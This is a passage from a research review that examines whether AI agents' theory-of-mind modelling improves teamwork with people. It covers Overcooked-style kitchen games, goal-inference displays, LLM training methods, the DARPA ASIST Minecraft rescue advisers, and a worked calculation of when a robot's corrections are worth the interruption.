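Talking to the agent didn't help either. Averaged over both versions of the agent, people scored about 179 when nobody could send messages and about 164 when both partners could. Zhang and colleagues report a significant effect of communication on scores. Teams with two-way messages also had 0.77 more failures (such as fires and missed orders) per game than teams in which only the person could send messages (p < 0.01).

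Participants said sending messages added to their workload. But most of those who could send them sent fewer than one per game, so typing or clicking can't have taken much time. Reading the agent's messages, or deciding whether to answer, may have been more of a distraction. Most people who received messages said it was hard to pay attention to them while cooking, although some said the messages saved them from doing a job the agent had already taken on. The groups also contained different people, only 16 to 18 in each, so differences in skill may have contributed.

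The result seems to conflict with the sushi study, in which messages reduced errors, but the two studies' messages differed. The sushi expert sent only messages that seemed worth the interruption, and they gave people facts they had forgotten or missed. The burger agent mostly had plans and requests to share. It could stay silent, but its instructions didn't ask it to consider whether a message was worth the interruption.

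### Showing people what the agent thinks they want

An agent that has inferred someone's goal could also show them its guess so they can correct it. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this online with 279 people. Each participant moved a worker to one of four numbered stations. A program controlled a second character, the fetcher, which had to bring the right tool to that station without being told which station it was. The score was the number of steps until the fetcher joined the worker, so participants did better if their route revealed the goal early.

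The fetcher started by treating all the stations as equally likely. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled the probabilities so that they added up to 1. It committed itself to a station once the probability passed 0.95. Suppose there are only two stations, one to the left and one to the right, and the worker takes one step left. The probability for the left station becomes:

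0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.952

That is just enough for the fetcher to set off. With two stations on each side, the same step leaves the two on the left with a probability of 0.476 each. The fetcher then makes a move that suits both if it can, and otherwise waits.

One group of participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see this by pressing a button, and a third couldn't see it. The fetcher inferred the worker's goal in every condition, so the experiment tests only the value of showing the inference.

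The display made almost no difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965) or the time people took (p = 0.928). It also did not significantly affect their satisfaction (p = 0.11) or how demanding they found the task (p = 0.235).

Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration. They base this on written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Among people who never saw the fetcher's guesses, 36% said its behaviour confused them. Among those who always saw them, 49% described trying to influence it, such as by coaxing it towards the right toolbox. But in the group with the button, 45% still complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive. The answers suggest that some people understood the fetcher better, but they are weaker evidence than a difference in the satisfaction ratings would have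 been.

Hoegerman and colleagues' robot arm, which also displayed its guess about the person's goal, did save people work. But the version that did best also adjusted how it interpreted people's inputs to allow for what they had seen on the screen. The fetcher interpreted the worker's movements the same way whether or not the participant could see its guesses. The fetcher's behaviour also revealed some of what the display showed, because a fetcher that stands still is probably unsure.

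### Better test scores, similar conversations

Developers can also try to improve a language model's theory of mind without adding a separate module. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* Two change only the instructions. One tells the model to think ahead and reflect before it answers, and the other tells it to take the user's perspective. The other two train the model further, one on example answers and the other by reinforcement learning. The researchers applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024.

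These techniques had raised both models' scores on written theory-of-mind tests, where the model reads a story and picks an answer. Gong and colleagues tested whether the techniques also helped in conversation, first with simulated users who needed help with a definite goal, such as solving a maths or physics problem, writing code or editing a document.

None of the techniques reliably improved performance on these tasks. On a set of maths, physics and moral reasoning problems, unmodified GPT-4o and its simulated user got 83.2% right, while the modified versions got between 82.6% and 83.4%. For Llama, all four techniques lowered the overall score slightly. Training on examples cut its physics score by 6.6 percentage points, the only significant change in this set.

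The techniques helped somewhat more in conversations about mental health and emotional support. The instruction to think ahead raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of conversations and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another. Both gains were statistically significant. Further training with reinforcement learning lowered Llama's rating for ethics by 0.35 points on the first set and 0.40 on the second, but slightly improved its ratings for listening and empathy.

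To see whether people noticed any of this, the researchers recruited 100 participants. Each chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work, and discussed it with several versions of the same model at once. In each of three rounds, they ranked the replies without knowing which version wrote each one, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

The participants' rankings showed no significant preference in either the GPT-4o group (p = 0.52) or the Llama group (p = 0.94). They ranked the thinking-ahead version of GPT-4o first 29% of the time and the unmodified model first 22% of the time. With four versions, the rate expected by chance is 25%. The participants also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama.

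One reason may be that people want different things from such a conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a user says they took photos at an art gallery. The ordinary model invites them to ask a question, while the modified ones guess what they might want to know. Some people will find the guessing attentive, and others will find it presumptuous.

The study used real people only for emotional support. Gong and colleagues used simulated users for maths, coding and editing because those tasks have measurable results. But a simulated user may be clearer or more patient than a real one, and theory of mind should matter most when users are unclear about what they want.

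### Learning to predict the user's reply

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues report better results on goals of this kind. They train a language model to predict how the user will react to a draft and to fix the problems before the user sees it. The resulting partner model doesn't have to spell out what the user believes.

At each turn, the assistant chooses between asking a question, drafting an answer and submitting its last draft as final. If it drafts, it also writes the reply it expects from the user, and a fixed set of rules classifies that reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. If the reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it. This works when the assistant could have spotted the problem itself, for instance if it overlooked part of the request, but it has to ask when only the user has the missing information.

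During training, the simulated user replies to the draft it sees. The researchers also ask it how it would have replied to each draft the assistant threw away. The assistant learns to predict all these replies. It also learns by reinforcement from how well the whole conversation goes:

reward = task score − 0.01 × user's effort

The effort term counts the turns in the conversation and how much the two sides write. The researchers limit the influence of the prediction training to half that of the reward, so that the assistant doesn't learn to predict well at the expense of the task.

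The method was tested on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the larger Qwen3-32B playing the user. On hard competition maths problems, the assistant got 79.6% right, compared with 74.1% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also did better at coding and writing.

This difference is larger than the effect of prediction training alone, because the ordinary assistant also didn't draft, imagine a reply and revise. A closer comparison keeps that procedure and removes only the prediction training.

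| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Drafting and revising, without prediction training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (% correct) | 74.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| Coding (% of tests passed) | 48.9 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Writing (overlap with a reference text, out of 100) | 17.9 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

So about two thirds of the gain in maths came without prediction training. The remaining 1.8 points are close to the standard error of each score and could be due to chance. But when the researchers removed the penalty for effort, prediction training also raised the score on all three tasks, by as much as 6.3 points in coding. This consistency makes a real benefit more likely. With the penalty in place, prediction training also reduced the number of replies the user had to write, by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

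The assistant learned to predict the simulated user. In coding, the overlap between its predicted words and the user's actual words reached 43.8 out of 100, compared with 12.8 without prediction training. But the simulated user was a single language model, which may be much easier to predict than a variety of people. The rules for recognising a satisfied user also came from phrases in tens of thousands of that model's replies. A real user who writes "fine, I suppose" could be satisfied or dissatisfied. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

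### Choosing the one thing to say

The best result with real people comes from the trap-avoiding game that Gurney and colleagues summarised. The original paper, *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), explains how the helper chose what to say.

A player crosses a grid of 25 squares that contains three monsters, none of which the player can see. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, each step costs 1, and running into a monster costs 100. A helper can see all the monsters but may point out only one, before the player sets off. The helper's program predicts the player's route from what the player knows, then uses its own knowledge of the monsters to work out how that route would end. It does this for each possible hint:

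relevance of a hint = expected score with the hint − expected score without it

Suppose there are three equally short routes to the goal. The first passes monsters A and B, the second passes only B, and the third is safe. Monster C is not on any of them. A player with no information picks a route at random and loses (200 + 100 + 0) ÷ 3 = 100 points on average. If the helper points out A, the player avoids the first route but may still take the second, so the expected loss is 50. If the helper points out B, the player takes the safe route and loses nothing. The relevance of the three hints is therefore 50 for A, 100 for B and 0 for C.

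Twenty students played 28 maps with this helper or with one that always pointed out the monster nearest the start. They averaged 54.6 points with the relevance model and 42.9 with the simpler rule (p < 0.05). On the 18 maps where the two helpers chose different monsters, the averages were 59.1 and 40.2 (p < 0.001). The students also rated the relevance model's hints more helpful (5.6 against 5.1 on a nine-point scale, p < 0.005).

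Both helpers said the same amount, so the choice of hint must have made the difference. But pointing out the nearest monster is a crude rule, since that monster may be far from the player's route. A program that counted how many of the shortest routes each monster blocked would be a stronger comparison, and it would also choose B in the example. The relevance model also didn't need to infer what a particular player knew, because every player began every map knowing nothing about the monsters. The experiment therefore shows the value of predicting what an uninformed partner will do, but it doesn't test whether a program can track beliefs as they change.

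In this game, unlike in the burger kitchen, the helper has information that the player badly needs and can't get any other way. The player also has time to take in the hint before moving.

### A model that sounds as if it understands

Jiang and colleagues also had people play the helper, with a program as the player. In maps where all the shortest routes past one monster also led to another, people pointed out the most useful monster 80% of the time. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, did so 25% of the time when the researchers described the same maps to it in words. Its explanations resembled people's. It described the player's likely route and picked a monster on it, but it considered only one of the routes the player might take.

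Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, found a similar gap between apparent and actual ability. They tested whether a robot could use a language model to check how its behaviour would look to a person. In one of their 20 situations, a Fetch robot, which has one arm and a wheeled base, has to take a block to a place on its left or its right. It picks up the block and moves one step left. The model is asked whether an observer could now tell where the robot is going. This requires second-order theory of mind, as Persiani and Hellström's legible plans did.

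The other situations involve search and rescue, package delivery and two kinds of grid world. In some, the question is whether the robot's plan matches what the observer expects, or whether it hides the robot's goal. The researchers gave the same descriptions to 100 people. Answers from a September 2023 version of GPT-4 were statistically hard to tell apart from those people's answers.

Then the researchers added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot, and offered "can't say" as an answer. This was now always the correct answer, but GPT-4 chose it in only one of the 20 situations. The model had read what the robot did and answered as if the observer knew this too. A kitchen robot that relied on such a model might reach slowly and clearly for the sugar, then act as if the woman had understood, even though she had her back to it.

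People did much better on the one situation for which the researchers made a video. When the researchers blurred the robot, 15 of 20 viewers answered "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images recognised that the robot wasn't visible in the blurred frames, but still got the question about the observer wrong.

Verma and colleagues also report that GPT-4 often changed its answer when they repeated a question. This is weaker evidence, because the results they highlight come from the setting that makes the model's word choice most random. But the failure with the unseen robot is enough to show that a good score on the plain questions didn't reflect a reliable grasp of what the observer knew.

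Later models have done well on a task closer to helping someone. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), a simulated person wants to collect a gem behind locked doors. In one example, she walks to a red door and asks the agent for the red key. The gem she seems to want is behind both that door and a yellow one, so the agent should bring both keys.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 interpreted such instructions about as well as 52 human participants, though the models had seen seven worked examples and the participants had two detailed walkthroughs. The participants took the agent's role, so nobody in the study received the models' help. The study shows that the models could make useful inferences about what a partner wants, but it didn't measure how much those inferences would improve a team's results.

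### What newer models could change

Verma's result is the one most likely to be out of date. In 2026, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered most of the second-order questions in the test by You and colleagues. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a current model would probably do better than one in 20. It could still fail often enough to mislead a robot, so the method of changing one fact about what the observer can see remains useful.

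The burger study's results may also depend on its model. GPT-4o mini was too slow to choose each move, so fixed rules controlled most moves and the theory-of-mind module could update its description only six times in a game. Participants noticed that the agent neglected urgent orders and sometimes said one thing and did another. A faster and more capable model could act on its inferences while they were still useful, which might raise scores as well as make people feel understood.

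But a better model might also make a separate module less useful. If the model already infers what its partner is doing from the history of the game, switching off the module has little effect. The techniques that Gong and colleagues tested on GPT-4o and Llama might become less useful for the same reason. A repeat of either study with a better model could therefore find better teamwork overall but still no difference between the two versions of the agent.

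Other findings depend less on the language model. The fetcher in Amitai's experiment and the helper that pointed out the nearest monster each used a simple rule and no language model, and the relevance model used a planning program, so progress in language models is no reason to expect different results from repeating those experiments. People will also have limited attention for messages during a fast game, however good the messages are, although spoken messages might distract them less than written ones.

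In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) give language-model agents a fuller part in the work. In their game, a person and an agent have to match the colours of boxes, using materials they collect with different tools. Each starts with only one kind of tool, so neither can finish alone. The agents choose their own actions, talk freely, and have to discover what the tools do.

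Other language models then searched the records for five kinds of behaviour, including taking the partner's perspective, asking for clarification and reasoning about the partner's mind. They found all five in agents that hadn't been trained to show them. The models' agreement with human judges ranged from fair to substantial. Counting such behaviour doesn't show that it helped, since an agent can mention what its partner probably wants and then act as it would have anyway.

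The people who played with the agents were mostly positive about the experience. They liked that the agents stuck to the task, took the initiative and said what they were planning. They also wanted the agents to respond faster.

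## What AI advisers did for human rescue teams

Most of the experiments so far paired one agent with one person. In a larger team, an agent has more people to keep track of, and they can be wrong about one another. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, studied this problem in a four-year programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). Research groups built agents that watched people play Minecraft, inferred what they knew and intended, and later advised them. According to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, the researchers chose the video game partly because the pandemic ruled out testing people in person.

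The programme first tested how well the agents could judge players, and later let them give advice. This order helps in interpreting the results, because an adviser can fail by misjudging people or by judging them correctly but giving useless advice.

### Guessing what players knew

In the first study, planned in 2020 and reported by Huang et al. (2023), 57 people each searched a building alone for injured victims. Some had been taught what a beeping detector meant and which victims were worth more points, some had been taught only about the points, and the rest had been taught neither. Three human observers correctly identified which training a player had received 61.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Three of the programme's agents were correct 64%, 75% and 80% of the time. The agents also predicted more accurately whether a player would rescue the victim in view, scoring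 70%, 76% and 96% compared with the observers' 67%.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage. They had players' survey answers and a log of every action, while the observers had to predict from video without replaying it, and any victim they missed counted as a wrong prediction. Huang et al. suspect that the observers also relied too much on players' stated plans, which players didn't always follow. A simple model of past behaviour may be enough to predict the next rescue.

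The second study, *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021), tested false beliefs in 64 teams of three. Players left numbered blocks to tell teammates what was in a room. For two players, block 1 meant "no victim" and block 2 meant "regular victim", but the third player's instructions reversed these meanings. If a teammate marked an empty room with a 1, the third player might therefore go in to look for a victim. Predicting this mistake is a version of the Sally-Anne task in a moving game.

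This time the human observers did better than all six agents on all four tests: predicting the team's final score, identifying the map each player had been given, identifying the block meanings each player had been given, and predicting who would enter a marked room. The agents mostly did better than guessing, but they were furthest behind people on the two tests involving false beliefs, where theory of mind should matter most. Part of the gap may be because the observers could hear the players talk, while the agents relied mainly on data from the game.

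### The rescue task

The agents first gave advice in the third study, in 2022. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes 113 teams of three that each carried out two 17-minute missions in a partly collapsed building. The medic could identify and treat injuries. The engineer could clear rubble and knew which rooms might collapse. The transporter moved fastest and could detect victims from outside a room.

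Each player therefore knew things the others needed. If the engineer didn't pass on a warning, the medic might walk into an unstable room and stay trapped until the engineer came. The medic needed a second player alongside to treat critically injured victims, and players had to take every victim to the area for their type of injury. Players talked over a voice call and left markers that also appeared on a shared map.

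Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human one, and 84 had one of six AI advisers, which sent text messages. The AI advisers could see what each player saw and did, and could work out from this, for example, that the medic hadn't seen a warning marker. They didn't know where undiscovered victims were, so they couldn't simply direct the team to the next one.

### How one adviser chose its messages

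The University of Southern California's agent used recursive POMDPs, which nest models of other decision-makers much as I-POMDPs do. In 2021 it compared several possible models of each player. The 2022 version, which Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) describe in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, modelled five qualities of the team: how well the members managed their emotions, coordinated, stayed motivated, kept track of resources and helped one another. It didn't directly model the players or the building.

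The adviser got its information from other research groups' programs, including one that measured the team's collective effort and another that tracked progress on joint activities. It used these measures to update its estimates of the five qualities, using the same kind of reasoning as Bayesian theory of mind. It then calculated how much each available message should improve those qualities.

Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 that the team is coordinating well. Then joint work stalls, which it expects 20% of the time in a well-coordinated team and 60% of the time in a badly coordinated one. The probability of good coordination falls to:

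0.6 × 0.2 ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.33

If a reminder has a 30% chance of fixing bad coordination, its expected benefit rises from 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.20, so the adviser has more reason to send it.

The adviser had seven kinds of message and could send each only once per mission. It could congratulate a player on moving a victim, point out that someone wasn't responding to a teammate, suggest helping a player with many unanswered requests, or ask an idle team whether something was wrong. It could also remind the team that it was still early and exploring was worthwhile, or that time was running out. Between missions, it could bring up a time when a player had been stuck for a long while.

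Pynadath and colleagues set up the links in this model with "significant guesswork". They also built in the assumption that messages help, so that the adviser would have a reason to send them. The model represented coordination and motivation, which aren't beliefs or goals, so it was closer to a partner model of the whole team than to theory of mind about its members.

### Advised and unadvised teams

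The advisers did not clearly raise scores. Bendell and colleagues compared the second-mission scores of teams with no adviser, a human adviser and an AI adviser, and found no significant overall difference (p = 0.382). Pynadath and colleagues report that even teams with human advisers did not do significantly better than teams with none. But with 14 teams in one group and 15 in the other, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

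Teams with the Southern California adviser had the lowest scores. They had generally done worse on tests of game skill beforehand, and their adviser sent the fewest messages. But they scored highest for collective effort, even above teams with a human adviser. The adviser was meant to improve teamwork and had no model of the task, so it may have partly succeeded without helping teams rescue more people.

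Pynadath and colleagues also compared players' behaviour before and after each message. After the adviser pointed out that someone was ignoring requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. That is weak evidence, because 18 coin tosses would give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. After the message about a player with many unanswered requests, the problem became less frequent in only two of 20 missions. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the message.

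In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the study using only transcripts of what players said. They sorted missions into eight groups by the words players used, then ranked the groups by average score, which ranged from 421 to 635. Of the 28 missions without an adviser, 16 fell into the top three groups, compared with nine of the 28 with the Southern California adviser. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the unadvised teams did better because they were stronger teams, not because they had no adviser.

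Their evidence doesn't settle this, because the transcripts come from the missions, where a distracting adviser could have changed how a team talked and so moved it into a lower group. The skill tests taken before the missions are better evidence that the Southern California adviser's teams were weaker from the start.

In the same analysis, conversations developed differently with each of the six AI advisers than with no adviser, while the human adviser made no significant difference. The changes weren't clearly improvements. After messages from five of the AI advisers, teams moved to a lower-ranked group slightly more often than to a higher one, but after messages from the Southern California adviser, they moved up 32.5% of the time and down 20%. Two of the paper's authors had helped build that adviser, and teams that start low have more room to move up.

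### Weaker teams gained most

The best evidence for a benefit comes from teams that seemed likely to struggle. Before the missions, Bendell and colleagues measured players' sense of direction, gaming experience and task skill. They also measured how well players read emotions from people's eyes, how they dealt with others socially, and how much they liked working in groups. They then compared teams low in both task skills and teamwork with teams high in both.

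| Outcome | Overall effect of adviser type | Whether the effect depended on the team's potential |
|---|---|---|
| Mission score | p = 0.382 | p = 0.019 |
| Victims treated but not evacuated | p = 0.965 | p = 0.821 |
| Time lost to trapped players | p = 0.005 | p = 0.144 |
| Use of markers | p = 0.161 | p < 0.001 |

Low-potential teams with an AI adviser scored higher than those with no adviser, and gained about as much as those with a human adviser. They also used the markers more effectively. High-potential teams did not benefit from AI advice, and Bendell and colleagues say it may have lowered their scores.

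Summaries of this result differ. The paper's abstract describes improvements for low-potential teams "across mission outcome measures", but the effect of advice varied significantly with team potential on only two of the four outcomes. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, the researchers' popular account, goes further, saying that socially intelligent agents could significantly improve team performance, particularly in weaker teams. But the paper found no significant improvement in scores across both kinds of team.

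The result for weaker teams also rests on small numbers. Only 13 unadvised teams had complete profiles, and just over half of all profiled teams fell into the two groups compared, so there were probably only a handful of unadvised low-potential teams. If the advice did help weaker teams, it may have done so by reminding inexperienced players of things that better players already did, which a printed checklist might also do.

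Overall, advice reduced the time teams lost when players were trapped. Tracking players' knowledge should help with this problem, because only the engineer knew which rooms were dangerous. But general reminders to share warnings could also have reduced the lost time.

### Which messages went with better scores

Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, classified the AI advisers' messages and found that 14% explicitly mentioned what a player seemed to think, need or intend. Teams that received more of these messages had lower scores (r = −0.286) and rescued fewer critical victims (r = −0.242).

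One such message told a player that they seemed to need help with a critical victim and should ask their teammates, which the player probably knew already. Another told a player that the medic seemed to be treating victims regardless of how badly hurt they were, which the player may not have known. Theory of mind should be more useful for telling people what they don't know than for describing their own thoughts to them.

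But this doesn't show that the messages lowered scores, since an adviser is more likely to say that someone needs help when a team is in trouble. The share of messages that mentioned mental states had almost no relationship with the score (r = −0.076). The analysis also classified messages by their wording, so if an adviser inferred that the medic had missed a marker but said only where the marker was, the message wouldn't count as a theory-of-mind message.

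A second paper, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), compared practical messages with encouragement. Scores were higher when a larger share of messages gave useful information (r = 0.322) or updates on the mission (r = 0.252), and lower when a larger share tried to motivate people (r = −0.241). These correlations are modest, and the strongest accounts for about 10% of the variation in scores.

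Encouragement made up 30% of all messages. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. An adviser that weighed the downside of interrupting, as the sushi robot's rule did, would have stopped much sooner. The results may therefore reflect the effects of repetitive praise more than those of encouragement in general.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, found that messages about mental states were linked to different team behaviour depending on the adviser. When a larger share of an adviser's messages mentioned mental states, teams with one adviser placed more markers (r = 0.595), and teams with another removed more outdated markers (r = 0.705). This suggests that such messages could sometimes help people share information. But each adviser had only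 about 14 teams, and the researchers warn that their exploratory tests make false positives more likely.

### An adviser is not a partner

The programme deliberately limited the AI advisers to supporting teamwork, so they couldn't carry victims, clear rubble or do any other physical work. The study therefore can't show whether theory of mind helps an agent divide work fairly or stay out of people's way. An adviser that inferred the medic hadn't seen a warning could only send another message, whereas a robot partner could also clear the room itself without interrupting anyone.

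The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of theory of mind. The six advisers differed in their methods, what they said and how often they spoke, and Bendell and colleagues grouped all six together for the main analysis. All six had access to the players' profiles, so the study can't show whether the profiles improved their advice. No team worked with an otherwise identical adviser that had its model of the players switched off.

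### What the public games can test

The programme's largest public dataset contains 1,160 games from a fourth study. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) explains that the task was bomb disposal, although ASU News discusses the games alongside search and rescue. A bomb could need tools of three colours, but each player could carry only two, and using the first tool started a 15-second countdown. Teams could return to a shop to plan for as long as they liked, and players could answer the adviser by choosing from prepared replies.

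The paper analyses 1,095 completed games. Teams that scored higher rated their teamwork more highly, but their scores had no significant influence on how they rated the adviser. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an adviser helped. Only 276 people played these games, one of them 131 times, so the games provide much less independent evidence than 1,095 games with different players would.

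Other researchers can use these records to study how people's responses to an adviser change over many games, or to test whether a newer model can infer what each player knew. They have already reused the programme's data in other ways. *TRIBE* found that teams' planning conversations predicted their scores in the bomb task better than their conversations in the rescue task had predicted their scores there. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) used the rescue transcripts, and *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) compared simulated teams with the real ones.

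Testing a new adviser still requires new games, because recordings can't show how players would have reacted to different advice. The programme has released software for its test environments and the code for the six rescue advisers, so another group could run one adviser with and without its model of what players know, while keeping the number and style of its messages the same.

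## Why the studies disagree

Jiang and colleagues' helper raised players' scores by working out which hint they needed most. Zhang and colleagues added a theory-of-mind module to their burger-making agent, but scores stayed the same. Both results can be right because the experiments differed in what people could see, how long the agent had to decide and what the researchers compared it with. Other studies differ in the same ways, and most of these differences can be checked.

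### How often beliefs differ from the facts

Tracking a person's beliefs adds little when those beliefs match the facts. The players in Jiang's study could not see any of the monsters, so there was always something useful to tell them, whereas everything in the burger kitchen was visible.

Most of the Overcooked evidence has this limitation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately to investigate why self-play agents do badly with new partners even when they can see everything in the kitchen. In the largest kitchen, the agents averaged 163 with copies of themselves but only 59 with each other. The researchers then trained agents from starting positions taken from games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself, so it couldn't learn other agents' conventions, yet the average score with other agents rose to 140.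 The original agents had failed largely because they met unfamiliar situations, which is a different problem from misreading a partner.

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares and sometimes only one of them can see the recipe. In one of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves but −55 with separately trained self-play agents (wrong dishes lost points). Practising from varied starting positions raised the second score only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play, which had done well with people in the original game, reached 46. All the partners were AI agents, but the results suggest that success in a kitchen where both cooks can see everything doesn't show how well an agent would cope when its partner knows something it doesn't.

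Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured how much this kind of private knowledge matters. For two agents A and B, they estimated:

information flow from A to B = uncertainty about B's next action, given B's history − uncertainty about it, given both histories

If one agent's history, including what it sees now, helps to predict another agent's action, the first agent probably knows something that bears on what the other does. This flow of information exceeded the chance level in one of five original Overcooked kitchens and in nine of 11 kitchens from OvercookedV2.

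However, agents with a memory did not score significantly better than agents without one in any of these 16 kitchens. A game can therefore give agents a reason to watch their partner without making them remember what the partner saw earlier, which false-belief tasks usually require. (Tessera and colleagues tested only two common training methods, and a better method might have made more use of memory.)

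For modelling to help, a person's false belief also has to affect the task. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) point out in *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming* that learning a fact about a person can't help a robot collaborate with her if that fact doesn't affect what she does.

### How well the estimates fit real people

In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) tested how well a program could estimate what people believed. Thirty people played a version of Overcooked that showed them only the area in front of them. Every 30 seconds, the game paused and they answered two multiple-choice questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. Afterwards, the researchers replayed the games to a program that tracked what had come into each person's view and predicted their answers.

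On their poster, Kolb and Feigh report that these predictions were about 50–75% accurate. People's own answers were about 60–80% correct, so a program that assumed everyone knew the true state of the kitchen would have predicted the answers at least as well as the one that tracked beliefs.

Kolb and Feigh's explanation is that people quickly saw the changes that mattered but didn't always recall them. The program assumed perfect perception and had no way to represent forgetting. Using GPT-4 instead of handwritten rules to answer the questions made little difference, probably because GPT-4 worked from the same record of what each person had seen.

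*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, tested in a simulated house. A simulated person comes home to find that most things have moved, and a robot follows her from room to room, estimating where she thinks everything is. Its estimates were off by about 0.36 metres per object on average. But the simulated person noticed everything in view and updated her memory by the same rules as the robot. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, but they note that nobody has collected data on what people are aware of in a realistic home or workplace. The system's accuracy with real people is therefore unknown.

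The robot then had to select which mistakes to mention. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, picked out the misplaced objects that mattered for an activity such as cooking. When it assessed the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but 44% of its picks were irrelevant. When it assessed one object at a time, it found only 41% of the relevant objects, but the share of irrelevant picks fell to 23%. Kolb and colleagues prefer the second method because they expect people to dislike wrong recommendations more than missing ones.

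Even an accurate estimate of what others believe may not change what an agent does. *EnactToM* (2026), a test for agents acting in simulated environments, found that several models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at completing tasks that depended on those beliefs.

### Whether the estimate arrives in time

The agent also has to estimate a person's belief while that belief still matters. Kolb and Feigh's players soon noticed most of the important changes for themselves, so a robot would have had little time to tell them. Buehler and colleagues' program was too slow for the sushi kitchen, whereas Jiang's helper gave its only hint before the player set off.

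The burger agent dealt with delay by attaching a condition to each urgent instruction. For example, it would fetch the extinguisher only if something was still on fire when the language model's reply arrived. This prevented some outdated actions, but the agent's description of its partner could still be 75 steps old in a 500-step game. That may be recent enough to capture a lasting habit, such as preparing the bread first, but it is far too old to show which burger the partner is making.

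### When a correction is worth the interruption

These conditions can be combined in a rough calculation. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented except for one acceptance rate. It compares a robot that corrects people with one that says nothing:

net seconds saved per step = p·d·a·s − [p·d + (1 − p)·f]·c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the person has a false belief that matters | 0.1 |
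| d | Chance that the robot detects it | 0.8 |
| a | Chance that she accepts the correction | varies |
| s | Seconds saved if she accepts | 10 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm when she has no such belief | 0.05 |
| c | Seconds lost to each interruption | 2 |

The robot speaks on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% of steps, which takes an average of 0.25 seconds per step. In Manchester, eight of 50 people accepted the robot's correction. At that rate (a = 0.16), corrections save 0.13 seconds per step, so the team loses a net 0.12 seconds per step. If people accept 80% of corrections, the team saves a net 0.39 seconds per step. The time saved equals the time spent speaking when people accept about 31% of corrections, so equally accurate robots could help the team in one study and slow it down in another.

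If the kitchen is fully visible and p falls to 0.01, the robot would waste time even if people accepted every correction, because 86% of its interruptions would be false alarms. Late corrections can also waste time. With p back at 0.1 and 80% of corrections accepted, the team would lose 0.06 seconds per step if delay cut the time saved by each accepted correction from ten seconds to three.

The best way to choose what to mention also depends on how often the listener accepts useful corrections. For every 100 relevant objects, Kolb and colleagues' first method would mention 86, along with about 68 irrelevant ones. Their second would mention 41, along with about 12 irrelevant ones. With the same values for s and c, the first method saves more time if people accept more than about 45% of the useful corrections, and the second saves more below that. In practice, though, someone who has heard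 68 irrelevant remarks will probably start ignoring the useful ones.

### People adapt too

The calculation assumes that the person's behaviour is fixed, but people learn how their partner behaves. If a robot always fetches the milk, whatever the woman is doing, she will soon leave the milk to it. The tea may then be ready as quickly as with a robot that predicts her actions, and the time alone won't show that she, not the robot, adapted.

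*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked experiment that showed this kind of change. People delivered a growing share of the dishes over successive games with an AI partner, but the team's performance stayed about the same. The agent could do most of the work alone, which probably hid what people were learning. Pairs of people, who had to develop a strategy from scratch, improved as they played.

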